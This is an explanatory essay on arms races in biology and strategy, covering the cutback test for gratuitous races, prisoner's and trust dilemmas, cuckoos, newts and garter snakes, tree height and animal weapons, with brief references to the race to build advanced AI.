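# Arms races in nature and history, and whether the race to build advanced AI can be avoided

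## What an arms race is, and when it is gratuitous

An arms race is a contest in which each side's improvement pressures the other to improve. The term comes from military affairs, where it describes rival states adding warships or missiles in response to each other. Biologists borrowed it for predators and prey and for males that fight over mates. Economists apply it to rivalries over status, and in the 2020s it has become a common name for the contest among companies and states to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some arms races give the participants something they need, while others consume a great deal of everyone's resources and leave the ranking unchanged.

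### Definition and types

The most exact definition comes from biology, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) by the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. An adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, may change the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, so that traits that used to be good enough for survival no longer are. The prey then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this happens reciprocally, the result may be an "unstable runaway escalation", which they call an arms race.

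Adaptation is an arms race only when it is reciprocal. A lineage may evolve thicker fur as the climate cools, but the climate does not respond to the fur. Dawkins and Krebs draw this contrast in a passage quoted at length in *Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle* (2013), a summary of their paper. A lineage adapting only to the climate would follow its random changes back and forth, while rivals that adapt in return give evolution a consistent direction.

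The arms race between foxes and rabbits is between lineages, over many generations in which the faster animals on each side leave more offspring. A single chase is not an arms race, because neither animal becomes faster during it.

An arms race also doesn't need a finish line, unlike an ordinary race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on whether states should hurry to build AI of broadly human ability, treats a clearly defined goal as part of what makes something a race, and remarks that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Two states adding warships have no set point at which one of them wins, and the one in front keeps its lead only until its rival launches more ships. Some contests have a finish line only at first. The effort to build the first atomic bomb had a clear goal, but states then went on accumulating bombs without one. Opinions differ on whether the competition over AI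 has a finish line. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the competition between the United States and China as having "no clear end state, no finish line".

Dawkins and Krebs classify arms races in two independent ways, as symmetric or asymmetric and as between species or within one. In a symmetric race the rivals compete at the same thing, while in an asymmetric race they compete at opposed things, such as pursuit and escape.

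| | Between species | Within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Trees of different species growing taller to reach the same light | Bull elk growing larger antlers to beat other bulls |
| Asymmetric | Cuckoos laying eggs that resemble a host's, and hosts getting better at spotting them | Queen and worker ants, over how the colony divides its resources among offspring |

The cuckoo and ant examples come from Dawkins and Krebs. The ants are a special case because queen and workers share a gene pool, so neither is a separate lineage that could pull ahead of the other. Dawkins and Krebs doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, since competing species tend to diverge (by living on different food, say) rather than escalate. Tall mixed forests don't fit that view well.

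They also list the ways an arms race can end. One lineage may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees have, or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end. The list leaves out an agreement to stop, because lineages cannot make one. Since states and companies can, it is worth finding out whether anyone needs a particular human arms race.

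### Necessary and gratuitous races

One way to tell whether an arms race is gratuitous is to ask what would happen if all sides cut back equally. If nobody would be worse off and everyone would save resources, the race is gratuitous, meaning that it gives no participant a lasting gain. A race is necessary if escalation produces something of value besides rank, or if an equal cutback would expose some side to a loss it cannot accept. "Gratuitous" and "necessary" are working labels, not established terms in biology or international relations, though the ideas behind them are older.

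The test comes from the economist Robert Frank. In a 2015 conversation with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin*, he describes the antlers of the bull elk, which span four feet and weigh forty pounds. A bull with small antlers loses his fights and may never mate. But if every bull's antlers were half the size, each fight would have the same winner, and all the bulls could escape wolves more easily. Frank contrasts antlers with the keen eyesight of hawks, which is good for each hawk and for hawks in general.

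*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rivals whose security depends on their relative capability. Each side's security equals its own capability minus ψ times the rival's, where ψ (psi) measures how much the rival's strength hurts. If each unit of capability also costs 0.2, which the original formula leaves out, a side that adds one unit alone gains 0.8. If both add a unit, each gains 0.8 − ψ. When ψ is 0.3, both end up 0.5 better off. When ψ is 1, both end up 0.2 worse off, which makes the race gratuitous. Each side still has a reason to continue, because adding its own next unit gains it 0.8 whatever the other does.

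In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson reasoned in nearly the same way. Britain and Russia could each build railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He wrote that if Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages might cancel out, leaving Britain no better off after spending a good deal of money. He concluded that Britain should build. The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes the memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and points out that Nicholson never considered the possibility that neither side would build.

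Equal cutbacks can hurt one side more than the other. Britain, as Jervis notes, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a country like that loses more from a proportional cut in all fleets than a land power does. In asymmetric races, it is also harder to define an equal cutback. For example, there is no common unit for how closely a cuckoo's egg mimics its host's and how well the host can see the difference. The best one can do is imagine a cutback on both sides that leaves the cuckoo's rate of success unchanged.

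In the study of war, the closest match to this pair of terms is the distinction between rational and suboptimal arming in Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004). Arming is rational when a buildup is the best way for a state to protect itself in the environment it faces, and the state should then arm even at some risk of war. Otherwise, the buildup is suboptimal and makes the state less safe. Glaser's distinction concerns one state's choice, whereas the cutback test concerns all the participants together, so the two can give different answers. Arming may be rational for each of two states, in Glaser's sense, while both would be better off if neither armed.

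Whether a race is avoidable is a separate question. A race is avoidable if its participants could agree on a cutback and make it hold. Frank's example is the road south out of Ithaca, New York, where businesses put up ever taller and brighter signs because a sign works only if it stands out from the signs beside it. Many towns deal with this by limiting the size of signs. The bull elk have the same problem, but they have no way to agree on a limit or enforce one.

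### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its standard models bear on whether a gratuitous race can be avoided. In each, two sides, A and B, decide whether to hold back or race. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's. The payoffs are Jervis's rankings of the four outcomes, reversed so that 4 is best and 1 is worst.

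In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better by one point either way, so A's trust in B makes no difference. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Joint racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

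In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race. The older name is the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. The hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
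| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This race is just as gratuitous by the cutback test, because both sides prefer 4 to 2. But now there are two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. Holding back gives A an average payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/2. For example, A expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from racing if *p* is 60 percent, but 2.2 and 2.4 if *p* is 40 percent.

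The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. Suppose that being the only one to hold back is a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1. A then needs to be more than 90 percent sure that B will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), uses payoffs that favor restraint much more. In the order that fits the paper's definition of a trust dilemma, these are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for the lone racer, 1 for joint racing and 0 for the lone restrainer. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice for A if the chance that B will hold back is above one ninth. Two people can therefore agree that a race is a trust dilemma and still disagree about whether to hold back.

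Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the bottom payoff in both tables, was the main thing that drove states into such races. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to go for the rabbit however much he trusts his companions, but a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be fairly relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it was an island and politically stable, while Austria could not because it had strong powers all around it. States also face problems the hunters don't. A government content with restraint today cannot bind its successors. Some states seize territory or resources abroad only to protect what they already have. And many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma.

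In a trust dilemma, anything that gives each side good reason to expect restraint from the other will help, such as inspections or a public pledge that would be damaging to break. Reassurance alone does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs have to change. A penalty that lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below 3 would make racing alone worth less than joint restraint, turning the game into a trust dilemma.

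Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that each holds back until the other races, then races in every round after that. A side that cheats gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Holding back is the better choice if, after each round, the chance of another round is greater than one half. But if the contest has a finishing line, where the winner gets a decisive prize, there is a last round, and nobody can punish cheating after it.

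Seeing people race does not tell us which game they are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman treat the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing hard against one another in a place where all the prizes are for checkers, so their strategy is a mistake. People also sometimes cooperate when theory predicts they will defect. When Frank and two colleagues had Cornell undergraduates play a prisoner's dilemma once, with partners they would not meet again, a high proportion cooperated. But Frank adds that in experiments where players learn that their partner has already defected, everyone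 defects.

### A tempting shortcut

Whether an arms race is gratuitous doesn't depend simply on whether it runs between species or within one. In *The Darwin Economy*, Frank comes close to saying that races between species are necessary, because lives depend on them, and that races within a species are gratuitous, because only rank is at stake. He compares the speed of gazelles with the antlers of elk. A faster gazelle is more likely to escape a cheetah, so he counts speed as good for both the individual and the species. He counts antlers as waste.

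A 2011 Slate review of the book calls the distinction bogus in evolutionary terms. When gazelles got faster, so did cheetahs. Running fast uses energy that could have gone into offspring, and legs built for speed break more easily, so cheetahs and gazelles would all be better off if they had stayed slow. When one gazelle gets faster, the cheetah eats the slower ones, so escaping from predators is also a symmetric race within the prey species.

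Much of this disagreement depends on who counts as a participant. If only the gazelles count, and the cheetah is part of their surroundings, the race is necessary, because more gazelles would be killed if they all slowed down equally. If the cheetahs count too, and slow down by a matching amount, the same running looks gratuitous. The examples of predators and prey, forest trees and fighting males will test the shortcut.

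## Arms races between predators and prey

Predators and prey have different amounts to lose in their asymmetric race. Dawkins and Krebs called this imbalance the life-dinner principle, after Aesop, because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. In a passage quoted in Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle*, they reasoned that mutations that make an animal more likely to lose races might last longer among foxes than among rabbits. A slow fox may raise some cubs before it starves, so natural selection should act more strongly on the rabbits and keep them ahead.

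Dawkins later described the rare-enemy effect, which works the other way. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he argued that an abundant prey species is unlikely to evolve much in response to a rare predator. If foxes kill only one rabbit in a thousand, a slightly faster rabbit will leave hardly any more young than the others, but every fox still has to catch rabbits. Britton (2009) explains in *Evolution in a host-parasite system* that the effect arises partly because some defences use up resources whether or not the enemy appears, so a defence against a rare enemy can leave the prey worse off overall.

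### Cuckoos and their hosts

Cuckoos are parasites rather than predators, but the same reasoning applies to their race against their hosts. The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. A few hours after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the hosts then feed it for about five weeks. Every cuckoo alive had a host that failed to get rid of it, while most reed warblers never find a cuckoo's egg in their nest.

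Cuckoos and their hosts have clearly evolved in response to each other. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes experiments in which he and Michael Brooke put model eggs into nests. Most of the cuckoo's European hosts threw out eggs that looked unlike their own. Birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely did so. Cuckoos that specialise in a choosy host lay eggs that match its eggs fairly well. The dunnock accepts any egg, and cuckoos leave a brown spotted egg among its bright blue ones.

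Good mimicry makes defence risky, because a host may throw out its own eggs by mistake. Davies and his colleagues calculated how defence affects the number of a reed warbler's own eggs that survive. A normal clutch has four eggs, and a cuckoo removes one before laying its own. Warblers that try to reject a well-matched egg pick the wrong one 30 percent of the time.

| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
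|---|---|---|
| Host accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Host rejects an egg that looks odd | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If *q* is the share of nests with a cuckoo's egg, accepting yields 4(1 − *q*) eggs on average and rejecting yields 3.6(1 − *q*) + 1.75*q*. Rejecting is better only if *q* is above about 19 percent. Across Britain, *q* was 6 percent, and the warblers accepted 97 percent of the well-matched model eggs. When the experimenters also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, a sign that the risk was higher, the warblers rejected 56 percent.

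It is harder to explain why reed warblers never reject a cuckoo chick, even when it weighs six times as much as they do. One explanation comes from Britton's model, in which egg rejection leaves so few cuckoos to hatch that the benefits of a second defence would not outweigh its drawbacks. He calls this strategy-blocking. Australian fairy-wrens, by contrast, accept the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo but sometimes desert the chick. They lose less by doing so because the long Australian breeding season leaves time for another brood. There the arms race has reached the nestling stage, and a 2024 article in Scientific American describes bronze-cuckoo chicks that look like the chicks of their hosts.

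Davies also reports Arnon Lotem's explanation for why hosts accept cuckoo chicks, which does not depend on rarity. Hosts learn what their own eggs look like from their first clutch. If they learned to recognise chicks in the same way, a pair whose first brood consisted of one cuckoo would reject its own young from then on, so it is safer to accept any chick in the nest.

Rarity can't fully explain why hosts accept parasites' eggs either. The Jacobin cuckoo lays in about one bulbul nest in five, according to National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”*. Its egg is white and twice the size of the bulbul's speckled ones, yet the bulbuls accept it. Some hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence. Davies's best evidence for such a lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American parasite that spread as people cleared the forests. Grassland birds,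 which have lived with cowbirds for a long time, reject their eggs more often than forest birds that met them recently.

### When prey stay ahead

The life-dinner principle and the rare-enemy effect make opposite predictions about which side should be ahead. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) combines both in one mathematical model. In the model, the two population sizes are fixed, so each death makes room for one young animal, and an animal's reproductive success is proportional to its lifespan. Prey die from this predator's attacks or from other causes, such as disease. Predators die of hunger, which kills more of them as their hunting success falls, or from other causes. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a slightly better chance of winning an encounter.

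Let *p* be the share of attacks that end in a kill. The formulas for the strength of selection can then be rearranged as follows:

- Selection on prey = (1/*p*) × the share of prey deaths that this predator causes
- Selection on predators = (1/*p*) × the share of predator deaths that hunger causes

The life-dinner principle therefore holds only when predators cause a larger share of prey deaths than hunger causes of predator deaths. Suppose there are ten rabbits per fox and each fox kills five rabbits a year. Foxes then kill rabbits at a rate of 0.5 per rabbit per year. If other causes kill rabbits at the same rate, foxes cause half of all rabbit deaths. If hunger causes a quarter of fox deaths, selection is twice as strong on the rabbits as on the foxes. But with a hundred rabbits per fox, the rate falls to 0.05, and foxes cause only about 9 percent of rabbit deaths. Selection is then almost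 three times as strong on the foxes as on the rabbits, although losing a chase is just as bad for a rabbit as before.

If prey die only from being caught and predators die only from failing to catch prey, selection is equally strong on both sides, however easily the predators starve.

In a second model, McLean and colleagues let running speed evolve. Speeds vary within each species, and the faster animal wins each encounter. Selection on both species is strongest when their average speeds are equal, and it weakens as one pulls ahead. If nearly every fox can outrun nearly every rabbit, a slightly faster rabbit still gets caught. Often both species end up getting faster at the same pace, with a constant gap between them. Prey are ahead unless they greatly outnumber their predators, in which case the predators are ahead.

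Predators can also gain a larger lead than prey can. They sometimes get so far ahead that almost every attack succeeds, but prey never reach the point where almost every attack fails. Predators that keep failing go hungry, which strengthens selection on them, whereas prey can persist alongside a deadly enemy that they seldom meet.

Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so the model counts against the life-dinner principle as a general rule. McLean and colleagues also cite research on food webs in which traits for catching food typically evolve faster than traits for avoiding capture. Many predators fail in most of their attacks, but this isn't clear evidence that prey are ahead, because, as Humphreys and Ruxton showed in 2020, a predator may break off an attack to avoid injury. The model leaves out a good deal, including any drawback to being fast and any ability of predators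 to pick out weak or sick prey before attacking.

### Newts and garter snakes

Biologists have measured one race between predator and prey in unusual detail. Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry tetrodotoxin in their skin. This poison, also found in pufferfish, blocks the sodium channels that nerves and muscles use to send electrical signals. The most toxic newts have up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill ten to twenty people. The common garter snake, *Thamnophis sirtalis*, swallows these newts whole. In some populations, changes to the sodium channels in its muscles have made the snake 10 to 1,000 times as resistant to the poison as its relatives.

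To measure resistance, researchers time a snake as it crawls, inject it with the toxin and time it again. The standard measure is the dose that halves the snake's speed. A snake has to swallow about forty times the injected dose to slow by the same amount, so researchers can easily convert an injected dose into an oral one. A snake with the resistance of the genus's ancestors slows to half speed after swallowing about 0.11 milligrams. In the most toxic population, the average newt carries 4.69 milligrams, more than forty times that dose. Resistance also makes snakes crawl less well.

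Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the toxicity of the newts with the resistance of the snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used existing tests of 2,449 snakes. On average, snakes were more resistant where newts were more toxic (rank correlation 0.71). An arms race should produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the race is still going on in any particular place.

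Hanifin and colleagues calculated how fast a typical local snake would crawl after eating a local newt. Below 15 percent of its normal speed, the snake is helpless or dead and the newt gets away. Above 85 percent, the snake is unaffected and the newt dies. Between those speeds, a bit more toxin or resistance could change the outcome, so each species can still exert selection on the other. They counted places in this middle range as matched.

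| State of the race | Places | Newts | Snakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 18 | From weakly to extremely toxic | From weakly to highly resistant |
| Mismatched, race apparently never began | 6 | Little or no toxin | About as resistant as their ancestors |
| Mismatched, snakes apparently escaped | 4 | Moderately to highly toxic | The most resistant known |

The snakes were ahead in all ten mismatched places, and no newt population was too toxic for the local snakes to eat. The four apparent escapes were in the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada. Even the most toxic newts there no longer harm the snakes, so extra toxin doesn't save a newt and extra resistance doesn't help a snake. Selection for both traits has stopped, as it nearly does in the model of running speed when one species is far ahead.

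Genetics may explain how the snakes got so far ahead of the newts. In at least one of the four places, extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid in the sodium channel. A mutation like that can spread quickly and greatly increase a population's resistance in one step. Less is known about how newts become more toxic. In 2008 it seemed likely that they made the toxin themselves, but *The skin microbiome facilitates adaptive tetrodotoxin production in poisonous newts* (2020) attributes a role to bacteria on their skin. Hanifin and colleagues had already suggested that depending on something outside its own body might hold the newt back in the arms race.

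The survey has weaknesses. The researchers sampled only two newts in some places, and they predicted the effect of each meal from toxin doses rather than watching snakes eat. They also had to infer the history of each place from its present state. Where newts and snakes look matched, something else could be preventing them from driving each other's evolution. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, again found that toxin and resistance vary together from place to place. But they also found that the pattern closely follows the population structure of the newts, so the newts' ancestry and movements may account for part of it.

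Still, the results are the opposite of what the life-dinner principle predicts. The most likely reason is that a snake that picks the wrong newt may die, rather than just go hungry like a fox that picks the wrong rabbit, so the snake and the newt both have their lives at stake.

### Do predators and prey drive each other on?

In a 1986 paper subtitled *the failure of the arms-race analogy*, the ecologist Peter Abrams questioned whether predators and prey usually respond to each other by escalating. One of his reasons, as McLean and colleagues summarise it, is that a better defence can leave more prey alive for the predator to find. Suppose a fox attacks ten rabbits a month and catches half of them. The rabbits then get faster, and the fox catches only a quarter of those it attacks, but the rabbit population doubles and the fox now attacks twenty a month. It still eats five rabbits a month,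 so it is no hungrier than before.

The 2024 model keeps the number of rabbits fixed, so this objection still stands. In 1999 two of the biologists who study the newts, Edmund Brodie Jr. and his son Edmund Brodie III, narrowed the claim that Abrams was attacking. They argued that predators and prey are unlikely to evolve in response to each other unless the prey are dangerous. The newts are dangerous to the snakes, and there is strong evidence that both have escalated. Where newts are absent or harmless, the snakes have no special resistance.

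Abrams's objection is still fairly strong for harmless prey such as rabbits. The speed of rabbits and foxes is not enough evidence of an arms race, since each may have become fast for other reasons. Dawkins and Krebs themselves were careful not to claim that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

### How these races end

An arms race can go on for a long time without either side gaining on the other. The biologist Leigh Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each species keeps adapting, but so do its enemies, so on average it gains no advantage over them. Van Valen wanted to explain why old groups of species seemed to die out at the same rate as young ones. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that other researchers have since questioned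 the fossil evidence for that pattern. Biologists still use the idea.

Escalation often stops, sometimes because a species goes extinct. A parasite may wipe out its host and then die out too. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, think such conflicts might contribute a lot to the ordinary rate of extinction, outside mass extinctions, but they regard the question as open.

Perhaps more commonly, a race halts when the drawbacks of further improvement match its benefits. The reed warblers that accept a well-matched cuckoo egg have reached this point. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory example with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria became resistant to more and more viruses, and the viruses became able to infect more and more bacteria. Escalation stopped as the drawbacks of resistance built up. Both kept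 evolving, but different types of bacteria and virus now replaced one another without either side becoming stronger overall. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance has greater drawbacks, the two never escalated.

One side may also escape, as the garter snakes seem to have done in four places. What happens next is uncertain. If resistance is a burden and no longer useful, the snakes should gradually lose it. The newts might lose their toxin as well, and the race could then start again. Biologists have found patterns consistent with such a cycle in wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them. Brockhurst and colleagues take the mismatches between newts and snakes as a hint of the same cycle. Hanifin and colleagues disagree, and their data support them. Snakes that were losing resistance should have a moderate amount, still more than they need against the local newts, but the survey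 found no place where this was so.

### Are they necessary?

The race between newts and snakes looks largely unnecessary, because an equal cutback on both sides would leave the outcome about the same. If newts had half as much toxin and snakes half as much resistance in a place where the two are matched, a snake that ate a newt would slow down about as much as it does now, and about as many newts would survive. The snakes would crawl better, and the newts would be free of any burden from the extra toxin. Queller and Strassmann argue more generally that even the winner of such a conflict is burdened by its weapons and defences.

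However, tetrodotoxin also protects newts from many other predators. If only newts and garter snakes cut back, the newts would be more exposed to the rest, so the cutback would have to include every animal that might eat a newt. The result also depends on counting the predator as a participant, as with gazelles and cheetahs.

Newts and snakes cannot make a bargain, and neither species could keep one. If most newts became less toxic, any newt that kept its toxin would be more likely than the others to survive an attack, and its descendants would spread.

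Defences sometimes decline when a threat does. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos laid in 22 percent of reed warbler nests in 1985 but in only 2 to 6 percent a decade later. Davies reports that the share of nests in which warblers rejected a badly matched model egg fell from 75 to 25 percent over the same period. That is too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers were probably adjusting to the lower risk and could presumably start rejecting more eggs again if the cuckoos came back. A species that has lost its defences through evolution cannot recover them so quickly. The birds of Guam had lost theirs in the absence of predators, and the brown tree snake wiped them out when it reached the island.

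## Arms races among trees and among rival males

A forest tree uses much of its energy to grow a trunk, which gathers almost no light. The trunk lifts the tree's leaves above its neighbours' leaves, but if all the trees were short, they would get about the same sunlight. In *The Solar Economy*, an extract from his book *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), Dawkins imagines a treaty among the trees of a forest to grow no higher than ten feet. The canopy would look the same, only lower, and every tree would need far less wood and energy.

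He calls this the Forest of Friendship and then explains why it wouldn't last. A mutant tree grows to eleven feet. The extra foot of trunk takes resources to grow, but as long as its neighbours stay at ten feet, the extra light more than makes up for them. Its descendants spread until every tree is eleven feet tall. All of them now use resources to grow the extra foot and none gets more light for it, and the next mutant, at twelve feet, has the same advantage as the first. The trees stop getting taller only when growing one more foot would harm a tree more than the extra light would help it.

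Under the treaty, the trees might capture a little less light. Forests reflect less sunlight than grassland, partly because light that gets past one leaf can land on another farther down. A deep layer of leaves is therefore useful, but it doesn't need to sit on a hundred feet of trunk.

An oak shades beeches as well as other oaks, so trees race for height both between and within species, and the race is wasteful either way. Frank's shortcut of treating races between species as necessary therefore doesn't work for forests.

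### A contest for light

The best height for a tree depends on how tall the other trees are, so *Plant height and evolutionary games* (Falster and Westoby, 2003) treats height as a problem in game theory. It describes the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as inefficient for growth and attributes it to arms races. A toy contest illustrates how much such a race can waste.

Suppose that *N* trees split an amount of light *L* in proportion to their heights, and that each tree pays *c* per unit of height. If the heights add up to *S*, a tree of height *h* receives *Lh*/*S* and pays *ch*. Growing slightly taller brings it extra light at a rate of *L*(*S* − *h*)/*S*² per unit of height. The tree gains by growing until that rate falls to *c*. If all the trees are alike, *S* equals *Nh*, and the equilibrium height is

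*h* = *L*(*N* − 1)/(*N*²*c*)

If ten trees share 100 units of light and each unit of height uses up 1 unit of light, the equilibrium height is 9. Each tree receives 10 units of light, uses 9 to grow and keeps 1. If all the trees were half as tall, each would still receive 10 units but would keep 5.5, so the race is gratuitous by the cutback test.

| Heights of the ten trees | Tree | Light received | Spent on trunk | Kept |
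|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9 | Each tree | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| All 1 | Each tree | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| One 21, nine 1 | The tall tree | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| One 21, nine 1 | Each short tree | 3.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| One 0, nine 9 | The short tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, nine 9 | Each tall tree | 11.1 | 9 | 2.1 |

A tree that stays at ground level among tall neighbours needs no trunk, but it gets no light, and the other nine divide its share. A treaty holding every tree to height 1 would leave each with nine times what it keeps at equilibrium. But a tree that alone broke the treaty would do best by growing to 21, where it would take 70 percent of the light.

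The waste increases with the number of rivals. Together the trees use a fraction (*N* − 1)/*N* of the light to grow tall, which is half for two trees, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. This fraction doesn't depend on how much light it takes to grow wood. If *c* doubles, the trees grow half as tall and use the same amount of light.

Real competition for light can be harsher, because a slightly taller tree may shade its neighbour almost completely. *On strategies of plant behaviour* (Morris, Lundberg and Brown, 2016) uses proportional shares for roots competing over nutrients, but for stems competing over light it makes each plant's share proportional to its investment raised to a power α (alpha) greater than 1. In the toy contest, the light rule multiplies the equilibrium height by α. Ten trees would then invest more than they gained if α were above 10/9, and if α were 1.5,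 at most three trees could recover their investment. This fits the paper's model, which predicts that intense competition for light produces a few large trees.

Other features of plant life reduce the waste. Farrior (2014), in *Competitive optimization models, attempting to understand the diversity of life*, points out that a plant's neighbours cannot take all of its light. In her example, plants that compete for all their light grow taller until they have nothing left for seeds, while plants that compete for only half of it stop growing taller when they can still produce half their maximum number of seeds. If half the light were divided equally among the ten toy trees regardless of height, and they competed for the rest, they would grow to 4.5 and keep 5.5. Some light also reaches the forest floor. In the model from *A tree's quest for light*, a tree does better to stay in the shade and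 widen its crown if the canopy is very high or fairly sparse.

Soybean experiments have found the same kind of waste underground. *Competitive games among plants* describes a 2001 study in which Gersani and colleagues grew soybeans in shared or separate pots, with the same resources per plant. Plants that shared a pot grew more roots and put less into seeds.

Crop breeders have in effect imposed Dawkins's treaty on wheat and rice. *Wheat and rice fields are "forests of friendship"* makes this point about semi-dwarf varieties, which put fewer resources into their stems. Breeders and farmers decide which plants supply the next crop, so a plant gains nothing by growing taller and shading its neighbours.

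### Antlers, horns and duels

Rival males compete for mates much as trees compete for light. Douglas Emlen, a University of Montana biologist, has spent his career studying the weapons they use. He estimates in Phi Beta Kappa's *Exploring the Evolution of Animal Weapons* that even the largest antlers make up only about 5 percent of a bull elk's weight, while horns can make up 30 percent of a male rhinoceros beetle's weight, which he compares to spending your adult life with a coffee table fused to your head.

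Most animals have no such weapons. Emlen (2015), in *Extreme animal weapons*, proposes that very large ones tend to evolve under three conditions:

- Males compete intensely for the chance to mate.
- They depend on something scarce that one male can guard, such as a burrow.
- They fight one against one, rather than in a scramble.

Emlen thinks biologists had almost entirely overlooked the third condition, duels, although military historians had long regarded them as essential to arms races. In a scramble, several rivals can attack the strongest male at once, so a bigger weapon doesn't reliably win. Dung beetles are his best example. In The World's *For animals, and humans, having bigger weapons* (2014), he describes hundreds of hornless beetles in East Africa rolling balls of dung in the open. Other dung beetles dig tunnels beneath the dung, where females breed. Only one rival at a time can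 enter a tunnel, and he has to meet the male guarding it head on. Most of the beetles with extreme horns fight in such tunnels. The species may differ in other ways too, but diet or general way of life can't easily explain the difference in horns, since both kinds of beetle live on dung.

Large weapons can also prevent fights. An elk takes minerals from its skeleton to build its antlers, and some beetles with long horns have stunted eyes or testes. A weak male cannot spare that much from the rest of his body, so the size of a male's weapon is a fairly reliable guide to his strength. A smaller rival does better to leave than to fight and lose. Emlen concludes that the species with the biggest weapons fight least often.

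Measurements of the beetle *Sagra femorata*, whose males fight with enlarged hind legs, support part of this account. *Overcoming mechanical adversity in extreme hindleg weapons* reports that the male with the larger weapon won 69 percent of contests, and that contests escalated less when the two weapons differed more in size. Males with the smaller weapon still won nearly a third of the time, so weapon size is far from a perfect signal.

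Weapons have some value beyond rank because they deter fights, which spares both males injury. But deterrence depends on the difference between the males' weapons, and the stronger male would still have the larger one after an equal cutback. The cutback would go too far if horns took so little energy to grow that any male could grow a long one, because males would then have to fight to find out who was stronger.

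Deterrence also fails when the weaker rival gains nothing by withdrawing. *Game theory in biology* gives the example of newly emerged honeybee queens. Only one can inherit the colony, so they fight to the death even though they are probably sisters.

### How races over weapons end

Weapons stop getting larger when the added burden of a slightly bigger one equals the benefit of the extra matings it brings. Small males known as sneakers can make this happen sooner by mating without fighting. Some small dung beetles dig a side tunnel around the male guarding the entrance and mate with the female unnoticed, and in other species small males pass for females. If sneakers father half the young, the prize for winning fights is only half as large. In the toy contest, this halves both *L* and the equilibrium size of the weapon. Emlen argues in *Animal Weapons* (2014) that a race can collapse if sneaking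 becomes too successful.

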